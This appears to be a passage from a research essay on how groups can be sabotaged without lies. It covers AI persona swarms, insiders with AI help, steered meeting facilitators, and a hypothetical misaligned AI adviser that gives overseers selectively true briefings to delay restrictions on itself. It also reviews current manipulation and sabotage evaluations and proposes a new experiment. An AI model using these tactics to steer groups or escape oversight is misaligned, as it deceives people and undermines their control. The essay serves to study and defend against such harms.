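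Two of those harms need no false claim about the subject under discussion. Personas spread across many communities could make it look as if most people already agreed, even across a political divide. They could also tell each community a different story to keep the communities apart. Schroeder and colleagues expect the personas to use misleading information, but a careful selection of true information might be enough. Either way, the personas would be lying about who they are. Other harms on the list, such as filling the web with invented chatter so that future AI models learn from it, do need fabrication.

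*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft led from the University of Toronto, starts from a theory of how institutions work. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe government as a loop that takes in demands from the public, turns them into decisions, and explains those decisions so that people can challenge them. They then use existing political science to look for places where AI might break the loop.

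They found seven: public ideas becoming too alike, private beliefs hardening, congested bureaucracy, a flood of content nobody can check in time, decisions nobody can audit, AI developers' values displacing those of elected governments, and concentration of power. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (2026), their February draft, had only the first six. The list is a considered judgement about what matters, and other researchers could reasonably draw up a different one.

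Congested bureaucracy, in which officials receive more submissions than they can read, is the published threat closest to sabotage without lying. A request for records, for example, isn't a lie. Writing a comment, an appeal or a records request takes effort, which keeps submissions to a number officials can read. AI removes most of that effort, but many agencies are still legally required to process whatever arrives. Activists overloaded local offices without advanced AI after the 2020 election, sending so many requests for public records that staff, including those in Maricopa County, Arizona, had to leave election work to find documents.

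Checking identities would not fully solve the problem. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine a consultation in which every commenter is a verified person but most use AI to write. Officials who used to take a long, careful letter as a sign that its writer cared would now misread it. Nobody in this example intends any harm. An agency can also be overwhelmed because each citizen sensibly submits more to be noticed, so an overwhelmed agency is weak evidence of an attack.

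Similar reasoning applies to the flood threat in public debate, where writing something plausible is much easier than checking it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that the flood need not be deceptive, but their two main examples are fakes. One is a 2024 robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice and reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters. The other is a 2022 video in which a fake President Zelenskyy called for surrender. They give no comparable case of a truthful flood overwhelming a debate.

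*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reviews the emerging evidence under three mechanisms: persuasion and manipulation; cognitive offloading, where people let AI do their thinking and may get worse at it; and feedback loops, where people and AI systems learn from each other's output until both draw on a narrower range of ideas. Offloading and feedback loops can happen without lies or false statements. Yang and colleagues think the loops are already making ideas more alike. They are much less sure about fragmentation, the harm that matters most here, and say only that the loops may lead to it.

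The evidence on offloading also has gaps. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Gerlich in which people who used AI tools often did worse on measures of critical thinking. AI may have weakened their thinking, or people who dislike thinking critically may use AI more.

The remaining argument comes from a forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The post tells a story about a busy politician whose AI tries to make her distrust a longtime human adviser. The AI has earned her trust with correct warnings. She once ignored one about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. When the AI casts doubt on the adviser, she has little reason to treat this warning differently.

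The post suggests that such an AI would often not need to lie, because it could highlight some evidence and ignore other evidence. Its author admits to not justifying this point strongly, and the AI in the story does lie, using a fabricated think-tank report and synthetic emails from constituents. Weatherall and colleagues' computer model of selective sharing gives some support to the idea that an AI could mislead people with true evidence, at least when they don't know what it has left out. The story also suggests that honesty could help a saboteur, since the AI's influence comes from having been right so often.

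### Four threat models in one form

The table lists four ways someone, or an AI itself, might sabotage a group's deliberation without making a false claim about the matter under discussion.

| | Many personas in an open forum | An insider on a committee | A steered facilitator or summariser | A misaligned adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actor** | A state, company or campaign behind many accounts | A member with a private stake | Whoever configures the tool: its vendor, an employer or the organiser | The AI itself |
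| **Target group** | Online communities and agencies that invite comments | Boards, panels and committees | Any group that lets an AI run or summarise its meetings | People who decide how far to trust or restrict the AI |
| **Access** | Accounts that pass as separate people | A seat, old minutes and colleagues' trust | Control of prompts, order of business and summaries | Private conversations with several overseers |
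| **Steps in outline** | Join, then flood the channel or keep opposing camps going | Learn members' positions, then steer the agenda and prolong disputes | Set which points the tool stresses and which questions come first | Give overseers true but selective advice until they disagree or wait |
| **Abilities needed** | Consistent identities and varied wording | Predicting votes and timing remarks | Little beyond ordinary summarising | Long-range planning and hiding its aims |
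| **Main obstacle** | Finding an audience and avoiding detection | Acting in front of people who know the saboteur | Instructions and transcripts that others might inspect | Overseers who can read its messages, rerun it or replace it |
| **Visible signs** | Abnormal volume, or accounts that move together | Procedural proposals that keep favouring one result | Summaries that keep dropping the same kind of point | Advice that shifts when the AI's own powers are at stake |
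| **Strongest evidence** | Real campaigns with hidden identities, but little measured effect | Voting theory and the records of FBI informants | Experiments in which AI facilitators changed decisions | Mostly argument, with no known case |

### Many personas in an open forum

AI mainly saves this actor labour, which allows a larger operation. JTRIG's staff could each keep up two or three convincing aliases, and an AI could keep up far more, at all hours and in many languages. The actor would still have to find an audience, and difficulty doing that limited most of the campaigns that AI companies have exposed. A public consultation is an easier target because the agency has to read the submissions it receives.

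Schroeder and colleagues doubt that defenders could respond with friendly swarms, because outrage spreads further than calm explanation on most platforms and an honest defender can't impersonate people or play on their biases. They would rather platforms look for accounts whose behaviour is too well coordinated to be independent. This approach is suited to detecting sabotage without lying, because it doesn't depend on whether a post is true. But real grassroots movements also coordinate, often in sudden bursts, so a strict detector will silence some real citizens. A swarm could also learn to imitate these movements.

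Some groups of accounts behave oddly enough to notice. *GroupGuard* (2026) classifies attacks on groups of AI agents. In one, the attackers form a clique and reject everything outsiders say, to destroy trust and paralyse the group. Human factions do this too, so a moderator would need other evidence before banning anyone.

Agencies can use AI to sort and summarise what they receive. This makes 20,000 emails readable, but it doesn't show how many people hold a view, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that sorting errors would determine who gets heard. An agency can avoid relying on volume by inviting people at random, since an operator with a thousand personas can't volunteer them. In 2024, Taiwan asked 447 randomly selected citizens, in 44 online rooms, what to do about deepfake advertisements. An AI system combined their proposals the same day, which shows how much defenders can gain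 from these tools and how much a group may come to depend on whoever runs the summariser.

### An insider with an AI

Dana didn't need AI, and an insider already has the access that outsiders find hardest to get. AI would mainly help an insider learn what an agenda setter needs to know about the other members. It could quickly read years of meeting minutes and summarise what each member has supported, though minutes seldom record second choices.

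None of the experiments with human groups compared a saboteur who had an AI with one who didn't, so nobody knows how much an AI helps. It probably helps someone as skilled as Dana only a little, and someone who would otherwise misjudge the group more.

Insiders can influence the record of a meeting by manipulating its AI note-taker. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, expect some people to tailor what they say to the software more than to their colleagues, by repeating key points, using stock phrases and timing their remarks. Since people tend to treat the summary as impartial evidence of what happened, an insider who lost an argument in the meeting could use the summary to make it look as if they had won. A colleague should be able to detect the distortion by comparing the summary with the full transcript, but few people read transcripts.

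The committee may gain more from AI than the insider does. It can openly give an assistant everything its members know and ask which facts nobody has considered together, whereas the insider has to work in secret. An assistant used this way might have connected the overheating control unit with the pillows if both colleagues had written down what they knew.

### Whoever configures the facilitator

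Minute-takers had power over groups long before AI. Rowe (2026), in *AI meeting scribes haven't created new power dynamics*, recalls realising that whoever writes and circulates the notes controls the accepted account of a meeting. In his view, AI has automated this power and made it stronger and more subtle. The largest change is probably scale, since a vendor could slant the minutes of every committee that uses its product by changing one instruction, while a dishonest secretary can slant those of one committee.

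An AI facilitator's neutrality can depend on a few lines of text. The discussion aid in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) is instructed not to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise anyone's stance, or try to make people less extreme. Participants in a meeting would not normally see these instructions, and whoever configures such a tool could replace them without changing anything on the screen.

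This threat model has the best experimental support of the four, from the hiring and charity studies. No one instructed the facilitators in those studies to do harm, but current tools already have the abilities needed to follow such instructions.

Defenders who keep the transcript are in a fairly strong position, because they can ask another system or a colleague to check what the first summary left out. Asking several AIs for their opinions is much less useful if all of them have seen only the selected material. When Hu and colleagues had AI agents vote on rumours that truthful posts had hinted at, majorities still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of them, depending on the model. The figure was still 57.7% to 69.5% after the agents' conclusions were passed to a further decision stage.

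### An adviser with aims of its own

Suppose a company's board must decide whether to restrict an AI that briefs its members. If the AI keeps its present powers until the board decides, it gains from every postponement and doesn't have to convince anyone that it is safe. It could stress its real mistakes to the cautious members and the real drawbacks of restrictions to the impatient ones. These accurate briefings would leave the board further from agreement.

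AI changes more here than in the other three threat models because a human adviser gets tired, can't talk to twelve directors at once, and has a career to lose. The directors might also stop looking for gaps in what they know and stop raising their own questions, which would let the adviser set the agenda. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that solves problems before people have fully put them into words could weaken their curiosity and judgement.

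This threat model requires an AI that has such aims, hides them from its developers, and pursues them over weeks of conversation. The forum post assumes a hostile AI without trying to show that one is likely. It also focuses on persuading people of falsehoods, so the idea that an AI would settle for delay is an additional assumption.

Overseers have advantages over an AI that nobody has over a human adviser. They can read every message, rerun a conversation with one detail changed, and, as the post recommends, prevent copies of the AI from sharing a large memory. These precautions take time, and the post argues that people who distrust capable AIs will lose out to people who trust them.

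The post also suggests using AIs with conflicting goals to expose each other. But it lists five ways a person might react when two AIs contradict each other, and three of them begin with the person becoming "paralyzed epistemically". This paralysis would suit an adviser trying to cause delay. A board that plans to consult rival AIs should decide beforehand what it will do if they disagree.

### When the harm would be catastrophic

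Most sabotaged meetings would waste time and money. The blanket committee's decision could kill someone, but others might still catch the mistake. A safety regulator could test the blanket, a shop could refuse to stock it, and the manufacturer could recall it after the first fire. The harm is much greater when the group is the last check, as when an emergency panel decides whether to evacuate a town. A second body offers less protection if it relies on the same AI summariser as the first.

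Timing matters most when the saboteur can only cause delay. A lost week might matter at the start of an epidemic but hardly matters in a decision about a label. Fixed deadlines are attractive targets for the same reason. Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms that slowly build up doubt about electoral commissions or courts, until the public accepts "emergency" measures such as postponing an election or refusing to certify results. This is their most extreme scenario and involves more than one group failing, but a short delay at the right moment could cause much of the damage.

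Some decisions are also hard to undo. A company that publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can't get every copy back. The lasting effects of the Stasi's informers suggest that trust is slow to repair too. *Beware epistemic collapse*, another forum post, argues that even people who study superintelligence underestimate how far it could destabilise a society's ability to make decisions. This is only a forecast, but the possibility is serious because a society usually needs that ability to correct its bad decisions.

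A group can reduce the danger by choosing what happens if it fails to decide. If the blanket stays off the market until the committee approves it, someone who wants it sold gains nothing from a deadlock and has to win a vote. That seems harder, at least in the voting games where bots caused deadlock far more easily than victory. For AI systems, the same rule would make new powers lapse unless the overseers renewed them. The remedy fails in emergencies, where doing nothing is dangerous, and it helps anyone who wants to block a good product.

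### Ordinary failure and the cost of suspicion

A sceptic can point out that groups rarely need a saboteur to decide badly. Most of the human groups in the hidden-city experiment chose wrongly even though everyone was honest. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland argue that AI can improve public discussion, and they list many ordinary reasons it fails. People take in too little information, seek out what confirms their views, and count several reports from one source as independent evidence. They dislike their opponents and overestimate how extreme those opponents are. A few loud users dominate many platforms.

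Groups of AI agents can also be erratic. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) found that committees of five agents could reach different decisions after tiny changes in their starting conditions, even when exact reruns gave identical results. So if investigators remove a suspected agent and the group then makes a better decision, that single result is weak evidence of sabotage.

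Real decisions usually have several possible causes. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times story carried by Government Technology, quotes agency insiders who thought the flood of emails almost certainly influenced the air quality board. But it also mentions a federal prosecutor who had threatened legal action, a court ruling against Berkeley's gas ban, and residents worried about costs. The consultant behind the emails said almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI.

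Some people also expect societies to adapt, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that institutions may now have years to adapt rather than decades, and that the damage could weaken their ability to respond. This is reasonable, but they don't measure how fast the damage would occur or how fast institutions can adapt.

The sceptic is probably right about most failed meetings, and this can make accusations based on warning signs unreliable. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of every 1,000 meetings contain a saboteur, and that some warning sign, such as reopening a settled question, appears in 80% of those meetings and 30% of honest ones. The sign would appear in 8 sabotaged meetings and 297 honest ones, so an accusation based on it would be wrong about 97% of the time. Frequent honest failure also gives a saboteur good cover, as the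 OSS understood.

False accusations also do damage. In the number-agreement game, AI agents agreed less often after a warning about malicious members, even though there were none. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to discredit real users by calling them bots. California lawmakers want an official inquiry into the emails, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). There are good reasons for an inquiry, but until it reports, residents who sincerely opposed the rules will be under suspicion too.

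Fear of sabotage can also lead people to behave worse. Enríquez and colleagues describe a "subversion dilemma", in which people who expect their opponents to break democratic norms become more willing to break them first. Correcting mistaken expectations increased support for the norms. In a committee, the people most likely to attract suspicion are those who slow it down, including the engineer with an awkward fact about overheating. Dana could have got the objection dismissed by wondering aloud whether an AI had written it.

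People may become suspicious even of good arguments. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* starts from the predictions that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes and that it may not be reliably truthful. If both come true, finding an argument convincing will be weaker evidence that its conclusion is correct. A group that responded by ignoring all arguments would no longer be deliberating.

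Groups can avoid much of this harm with rules that don't require accusing anyone, such as pooling facts first and settling the voting procedure in advance. AI tools could help by tracing which claims depend on the same evidence. *AI for epistemics* proposes this, but adds that most of the work may be getting more people to want an accurate answer.

Identity checks are harder to apply without causing harm. They would stop one person from posing as fifty, but Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people lack identification, and that dissidents and whistleblowers may need anonymity to speak safely. The researchers suggest letting people prove they are real without revealing their names. This would protect an open forum from some fake personas, but it would not have stopped Dana, whose colleagues knew who she was.

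## What current AI safety tests measure and what they miss

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and outside researchers run their own tests. Several of these tests cover behavior similar to Dana's, but an AI that copied her could probably pass most of them.

### Honesty benchmarks

Honesty benchmarks give a model questions or scenarios and score its answers, usually without involving a human. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes several. BeHonest scores dishonesty in single answers, and DeceptionBench examines a model's reasoning over several turns. DarkBench tests for manipulative habits such as flattering users or trying to keep them talking.

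A model that never lies will do well on most of these tests, since few deception benchmarks cover statements that are true but misleading. DarkBench might catch a dishonest note-taker, because one of its tests checks whether a chatbot changes the meaning of a text when summarising it. It would be less likely to catch one that summarised every remark faithfully but put the remark about pillows on the last page.

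Akbulut and colleagues object that benchmarks can't show whether manipulation works, because that depends on whether a real person changes their mind. The objection is even stronger for groups, because the effect of a message can also depend on what the group remembers. For example, "They outvoted you last spring" won't affect a committee that has forgotten the vote.

### One-to-one persuasion studies

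Persuasion studies do involve real people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in the UK, which measured how far a conversation about a political issue moved someone's opinion. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and tailoring the message to the person mattered much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

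These experiments measure the change in opinion whether or not the model lied, so they would detect a model that persuaded people with true statements, but not one that acted like Dana, who didn't try to change anyone's opinion of the blanket.

Akbulut and colleagues also measured what people did. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read one-sided information on cards. The rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics and the other not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

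On public policy, both versions were more effective than the cards and did not differ significantly from each other. On investments, the manipulative version more often strengthened people's existing views, but it was no better at reversing views or getting people to stake their bonus. It had a clearer advantage on food supplements, where it reversed more people's preferences.

A model told to be honest can therefore often influence people about as much as one told to manipulate them. But telling a model to be honest doesn't guarantee that everything it says is true. In the policy conversations, 8.8% of the replies from the version told to be honest still contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 30.3% for the version told to manipulate.

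The list of tactics includes false urgency, pressure to conform and "othering and maligning". A system that checked Dana's remarks against this list might flag her reminders about old votes, but it would not flag her suggestion to start with the label or her accurate points in favour of the losing draft. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their one-to-one design only partially addresses group manipulation.

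### Steering someone to a bad decision

A test Anthropic published in 2024 comes closer to the situation of Dana's committee because it measured a decision. In *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models*, Benton, Wagner and colleagues asked people to play an employee making a business decision from a large set of documents with help from a Claude model. For some participants, the researchers secretly told the model to steer them towards the wrong choice. More aggressive versions of the model caused more wrong decisions but also made people more suspicious. When a second model screened the conversation and warned participants about manipulation, far fewer of them chose wrongly.

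The sabotaging model in this test could ignore evidence or distract the user as well as misrepresent the documents, so the test could catch a model that did harm without lying. But each participant worked alone with the model on a question the researchers had set, so the model couldn't split a group, drop an option from the agenda or cause a deadlock.

Anthropic's sabotage testing later moved further from this kind of harm. The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the model's safety tests, includes results from SHADE-Arena, in which a model tries to complete a hidden task while doing ordinary computer work. The test does not measure human decisions.

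### DeliberationBench

Persuasion scores also don't distinguish harmful influence from beneficial influence. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging a model's influence by comparing it with that of Deliberative Polls, the kind of organised public discussion that List and colleagues studied. They argue that if a chat with a model moves opinions in the same direction as a balanced discussion does, there is some reason to think the model's influence is beneficial.

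Researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects including taxes, energy and chatbots. They then asked 4,088 Americans for their opinions before and after a chat with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A quarter of the participants chatted about travel instead, as a control group.

Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chats, while the travel group showed no such pattern. But the polls narrowed the gap between the average Republican and the average Democrat by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 10, while the chats hardly changed it. The overall spread of opinions fell in the polls and rose slightly after the chats, although the rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

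DeliberationBench tests only individuals, because each participant talked to a model alone and never had to agree with anyone. The Deliberative Polls it draws on involved group discussion, but the benchmark uses only the private opinions people gave before and after it. These polls also end with a questionnaire rather than a joint decision, so there is no group verdict to compare with.

A model could match the polls on average and still divide people. Suppose five people rate a proposal at 3 out of 10 and five rate it at 7, for an average of 5. In a good discussion, they might all move to between 5 and 6, with an average of 5.5. A divisive model might move the first five to 1 and the others to 10, with the same average. The two results would look identical in the benchmark's main comparison, but Hewitt and colleagues separately report the spread of opinions, which would reveal the split.

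### Agents that contradict each other

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain et al., 2025) tests groups, but all the members are AI agents. Each team has four agents with different jobs. In the legal team, for example, one looks up earlier cases and another drafts documents. The benchmark contains 300 attacks of six kinds, and some just put a harmful instruction in the user's request. The most relevant kind makes two agents with similar jobs contradict each other so that the team fails or produces something harmful.

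Kavathekar and colleagues ran this attack on ten models using AutoGen, a software framework for teams of agents. It fully succeeded in 4% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and how the agents took turns. The success rate averaged about 10% when a lead agent assigned the work and about 23% when the agents spoke in a fixed order. This is some evidence that an honest chair can protect a group from obstruction.

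The success rates are hard to interpret because the teams also failed without any attack. When GPT-4 agents spoke in a fixed order on harmless tasks, they correctly used only 31% of the tools they needed. The model that judged the attacks also agreed with human reviewers least often on contradicting agents.

TAMAS could detect a truthful saboteur that stopped a team from finishing, since a failed task counts as harm whether or not any agent lied. But a team that finished on time after losing an important fact could still pass. Wan and colleagues' DelibTrace measures lost facts, but like TAMAS, it tests only groups of AI agents.

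### What companies have committed to test

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for. Under the current version (Google, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably cause severe additional harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

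The definition includes behaviour, so it could in principle cover a group's decision. However, the published study behind Google's manipulation results for Gemini 3, by Akbulut and colleagues, tested people individually. Google also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which someone uses a model to cause harm. An AI adviser with its own aims would come under a separate threshold for a model's ability to evade basic oversight and undermine human control.

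Google recommends only moderately strict security for models that reach the manipulation threshold, partly because such harm develops slowly and society can defend itself. That reasoning is sound for many kinds of propaganda but less convincing for sabotage of deliberation, because a society's defences depend on groups that can notice a problem and agree on what to do.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), by contrast, removed persuasion from the severe risks that OpenAI tracks. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under the new criteria, a tracked risk must be measurable and either instantaneous or irreversible, among other requirements. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed, but a slow loss of trust within a group would be hard to measure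 and is not instantaneous.

OpenAI returned to manipulation in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which it published in May to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets severity levels for the other three but not for manipulation, and it argues that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing before it.

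Monitoring works well against campaigns that need hundreds of fake accounts but poorly against Dana's methods, because her requests for help with an agenda would look like anyone else's. The framework's definition of systemic risk also gives the examples of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. A legislature could gradually lose the ability to settle anything without such an incident.

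OpenAI's policy may change again. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In September, OpenAI still used the framework to assess a new model in *Path to Astra*, which linked to the 2025 update.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires developers of the most advanced models to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code's description of this risk includes attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of "high-stakes decision-makers", a term that could cover an emergency panel or a company board.

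The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to model developers, not to the AI systems that other companies build with their models. An AI facilitator is usually one of these systems. A vendor could therefore instruct a model to slant every meeting, even if the model's developer had followed the code.

The AI Act itself bans some AI systems that manipulate individuals or groups. The ban applies only if the manipulation impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Manipulating the blanket committee might meet these conditions, because the blanket could start a fire. Whether the ban covers keeping a group from deciding anything is less clear.

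Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that enforcement of the ban and of the rules for advanced models was due to begin in August, along with a requirement for chatbots to identify themselves to users as AI. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August. These rules give regulators a reason to ask how a model affects groups, but developers still have no established test for measuring those effects.

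### The gap

Every test that involves people pairs one person with one model, and most measure how that person's beliefs change. The honesty benchmarks look mainly for false or deceptive statements. Dana harmed a group's decision, and the harm didn't depend on anyone believing something false.

| Test | Who takes part | What it measures | Would it detect Dana's methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty benchmarks | A model, sometimes with simulated users | Mostly false or deceptive statements | Probably not |
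| Hackenburg and colleagues | One person per chat | Change of opinion | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | One person per chat | Beliefs, actions and manipulative tactics | Perhaps her reminders about old votes |
| Benton and colleagues | One person per chat | Wrong decisions and suspicion | Perhaps her distractions, but not the split or the missing option |
| Hewitt and colleagues | One person per chat | Opinion change compared with Deliberative Polls | No |
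| Kavathekar and colleagues | Teams of AI agents | Harmful output or failed tasks | Only if the team failed to finish |

A test that treats a large change of belief as a sign of manipulation could even flag an honest meeting and pass a sabotaged one. Suppose an evaluator asked all seven members of the blanket committee, before and after the meeting, whether the blanket was safe to sell. In an honest meeting, the engineer and the colleague who ran the home trials would put their facts together, and most of the members would change their minds. Nobody would change their mind in Dana's meeting.

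Deadlock is harder still to detect. If a group spends an afternoon debating two good labels and chooses neither, an evaluator may find no false belief or wrong decision. The evaluator would have to know that a similar group without the saboteur would usually have reached a decision.

### Whether existing scores are good enough

Developers could reply that they don't need a separate test. Dana had to predict people's reactions and carry out a plan over several hours, so a model that could do the same would presumably score well on general tests of persuasion and planning. Those tests are cheaper than experiments with groups, and developers could run them on every new model.

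The argument is strongest when used to rule out a capability. A model that can't keep track of a long conversation is unlikely to choose the right moment to revive a dispute among seven people. OpenAI's governance framework similarly says that some of the company's evaluations can help show that a model has not reached a threshold but can't prove that it has.

But cruder sabotage takes very little skill. Stewart and colleagues' bots could not persuade or plan, but they deadlocked every game in which both sides had them. The AI facilitators in Parisi and colleagues' experiment moved money between charities without having a goal. A low score on a persuasion test would not have ruled out either effect.

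Persuasion scores also may not carry over to groups, because they don't carry over well between topics. Akbulut and colleagues found Gemini 3 Pro highly effective on investments and much less so on food supplements, and results on one topic did not predict results on the others well. The number of manipulative tactics a model used did not reliably predict its success either. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt.

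TAMAS provides a small piece of evidence that persuasion and disruption are different abilities. Kavathekar and colleagues tested an agent that only tried to persuade the others. It never succeeded, while contradicting agents sometimes did. The models are now old, so a stronger persuader might do better.

Persuasion scores may also fail to distinguish between models. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how their six models influenced opinions, even though participants rated the conversations very differently. Those models might still affect groups differently. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a dissenting agent helped groups running one model and harmed groups running another.

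To find out whether persuasion and planning scores predict how much damage a model can do to a group, researchers would have to score a range of models on all three and compare the rankings. Nobody seems to have done this. Until someone does, a high score on persuasion and planning is a good reason to test a model on groups, but a low score is only weak evidence that the model is safe to put in a meeting.

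## How a test for this capability could be designed

To find out whether an AI can sabotage a group's discussion without lying, researchers will probably have to let one try with consenting participants. The design below is a proposal that nobody seems to have run. It extends Córdova and colleagues' hiring task to give a saboteur more to work with.

### The task

As in the hiring task, three strangers use a text chat to choose one of three invented job candidates. All three see some of the ratings, and each also has ratings that only they can see. The best candidate is the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so the task has an objectively correct answer.

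The original task left little room for agenda setting. In the proposed task, members decide whom to discuss first and can strike candidates off a shared list. They can also appoint nobody, which is the right answer in some versions because no candidate reaches a stated minimum. They must agree unanimously within twenty minutes, so they can also fail to decide.

A fourth participant joins the chat in every condition but one. This participant sees the shared ratings but has no private ones and no vote, so it can't do harm by withholding a fact or, as Stewart and colleagues' bots did, by voting stubbornly. Nobody tells the fourth participant the right answer, because a helpful AI could then just announce it.

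### Seven conditions

The researchers would assign groups at random to seven conditions.

| Condition | What the fourth participant does | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | There isn't one | The group's normal performance |
| Helpful AI | Tries to get the facts pooled | Against no AI: whether an AI can improve the outcome |
| Talkative AI | Writes as much as the saboteur AI, but nothing that bears on the choice | Against no AI: the cost of an extra voice |
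| Honest dissenter | An AI that raises the best objection it can find and drops it once someone answers it | Against the saboteur AI: sabotage as opposed to disagreement |
| Saboteur AI | Tries to make the group choose badly or not at all, using only true statements | Against the talkative AI: harm beyond mere distraction |
| Human saboteur | Follows the same brief without AI | Against the saboteur AI: whether the AI does more harm than a person |
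| Human saboteur with AI | Follows the same brief and can consult an AI | Against the human saboteur alone: uplift |

The comparison between the saboteur AI and the talkative AI matters most. Any AI that writes a lot uses up the group's reading time, so a difference between groups with the saboteur AI and groups with no AI could come from the interruptions alone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used a similar control, an AI that chatted about a neutral topic.

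If groups with the honest dissenter do as badly as groups with the saboteur, the groups probably handle disagreement poorly, and the saboteur has shown no special skill.

Uplift is harder to measure cleanly. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the advantage a determined user gains from a model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. The human saboteur without AI should therefore have access to reference material. But search engines now include AI, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that people in a control group may also consult chatbots. A fixed folder of background reading would carry less risk of exposure to AI than live search, and the researchers could stop participants from leaving the browser window, as Akbulut and colleagues did. Human saboteurs with and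 without AI also need a bonus for succeeding, since real saboteurs have a reason to try hard.

### What to measure

- **Correct decision.** The researchers record whether the group chose correctly, chose wrongly or ran out of time. They count a group as a failure if somebody walks out. Córdova and colleagues excluded 48 of 186 groups, mostly because someone never cast a final vote. Here, that rule could throw away the meetings that the saboteur damaged most.
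- **Time taken.** The earlier hidden-profile experiments set a minimum or fixed length for the discussion, so they couldn't show whether a group was slow to decide. This one has only a maximum.
- **Private facts shared.** Without a facilitator, Córdova and colleagues' groups mentioned an average of only 1.7 of the six privately held ratings of the best candidate. This count may reveal damage even when a group guesses correctly.
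- **Questions left open.** The researchers list in advance what a careful group would settle, such as whether any candidate meets the minimum. Reviewers then mark each question as answered, dropped or never raised.
- **Trust afterwards.** Yan and colleagues used a seven-item scale that asks, among other things, whether anyone on the team would "deliberately act in a way that undermines my efforts". Members could also choose whether to do a second task with the same people.
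- **Whether anyone noticed.** Members say whether they think anyone was an AI and, separately, whether anyone was trying to hold the group back. Outside reviewers answer the same questions from the transcript without knowing the condition.

With this many outcomes, one may look bad by chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends naming a single primary outcome before the experiment starts. The obvious choice is whether the group decided correctly.

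### Checking that every statement was true

The brief would forbid false statements, but a model might still make them. A second model would read each message before the group saw it, break it into short claims, and compare them with the rating sheets and the chat log. If it found a false claim, it would send the message back for rewriting. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) used a comparable filter in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One model judged whether another's persuasive remarks sounded forced, and the system cut forced closing paragraphs before the user saw them.

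Some messages need special rules. The question "Why did nobody mention B's poor teaching?" presupposes that B's teaching is poor, so the checker should treat that as a claim. "References are usually unreliable" is about the outside world and can't be checked against the rating sheets. "I'm not convinced by B" is a lie if the speaker is convinced, but nobody can check that. The simplest solution is to ban the fourth participant in every group from making these last two kinds of claim, whether that participant is helpful or a saboteur, so that the ban doesn't reveal the saboteur.

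The saboteur AI also can't claim to be human. Yan and colleagues prohibited their AIs from revealing that they were artificial, but if only the AIs avoided the question, others could identify them by their silence. So no one in any group, human or AI, would answer questions about identity until the end.

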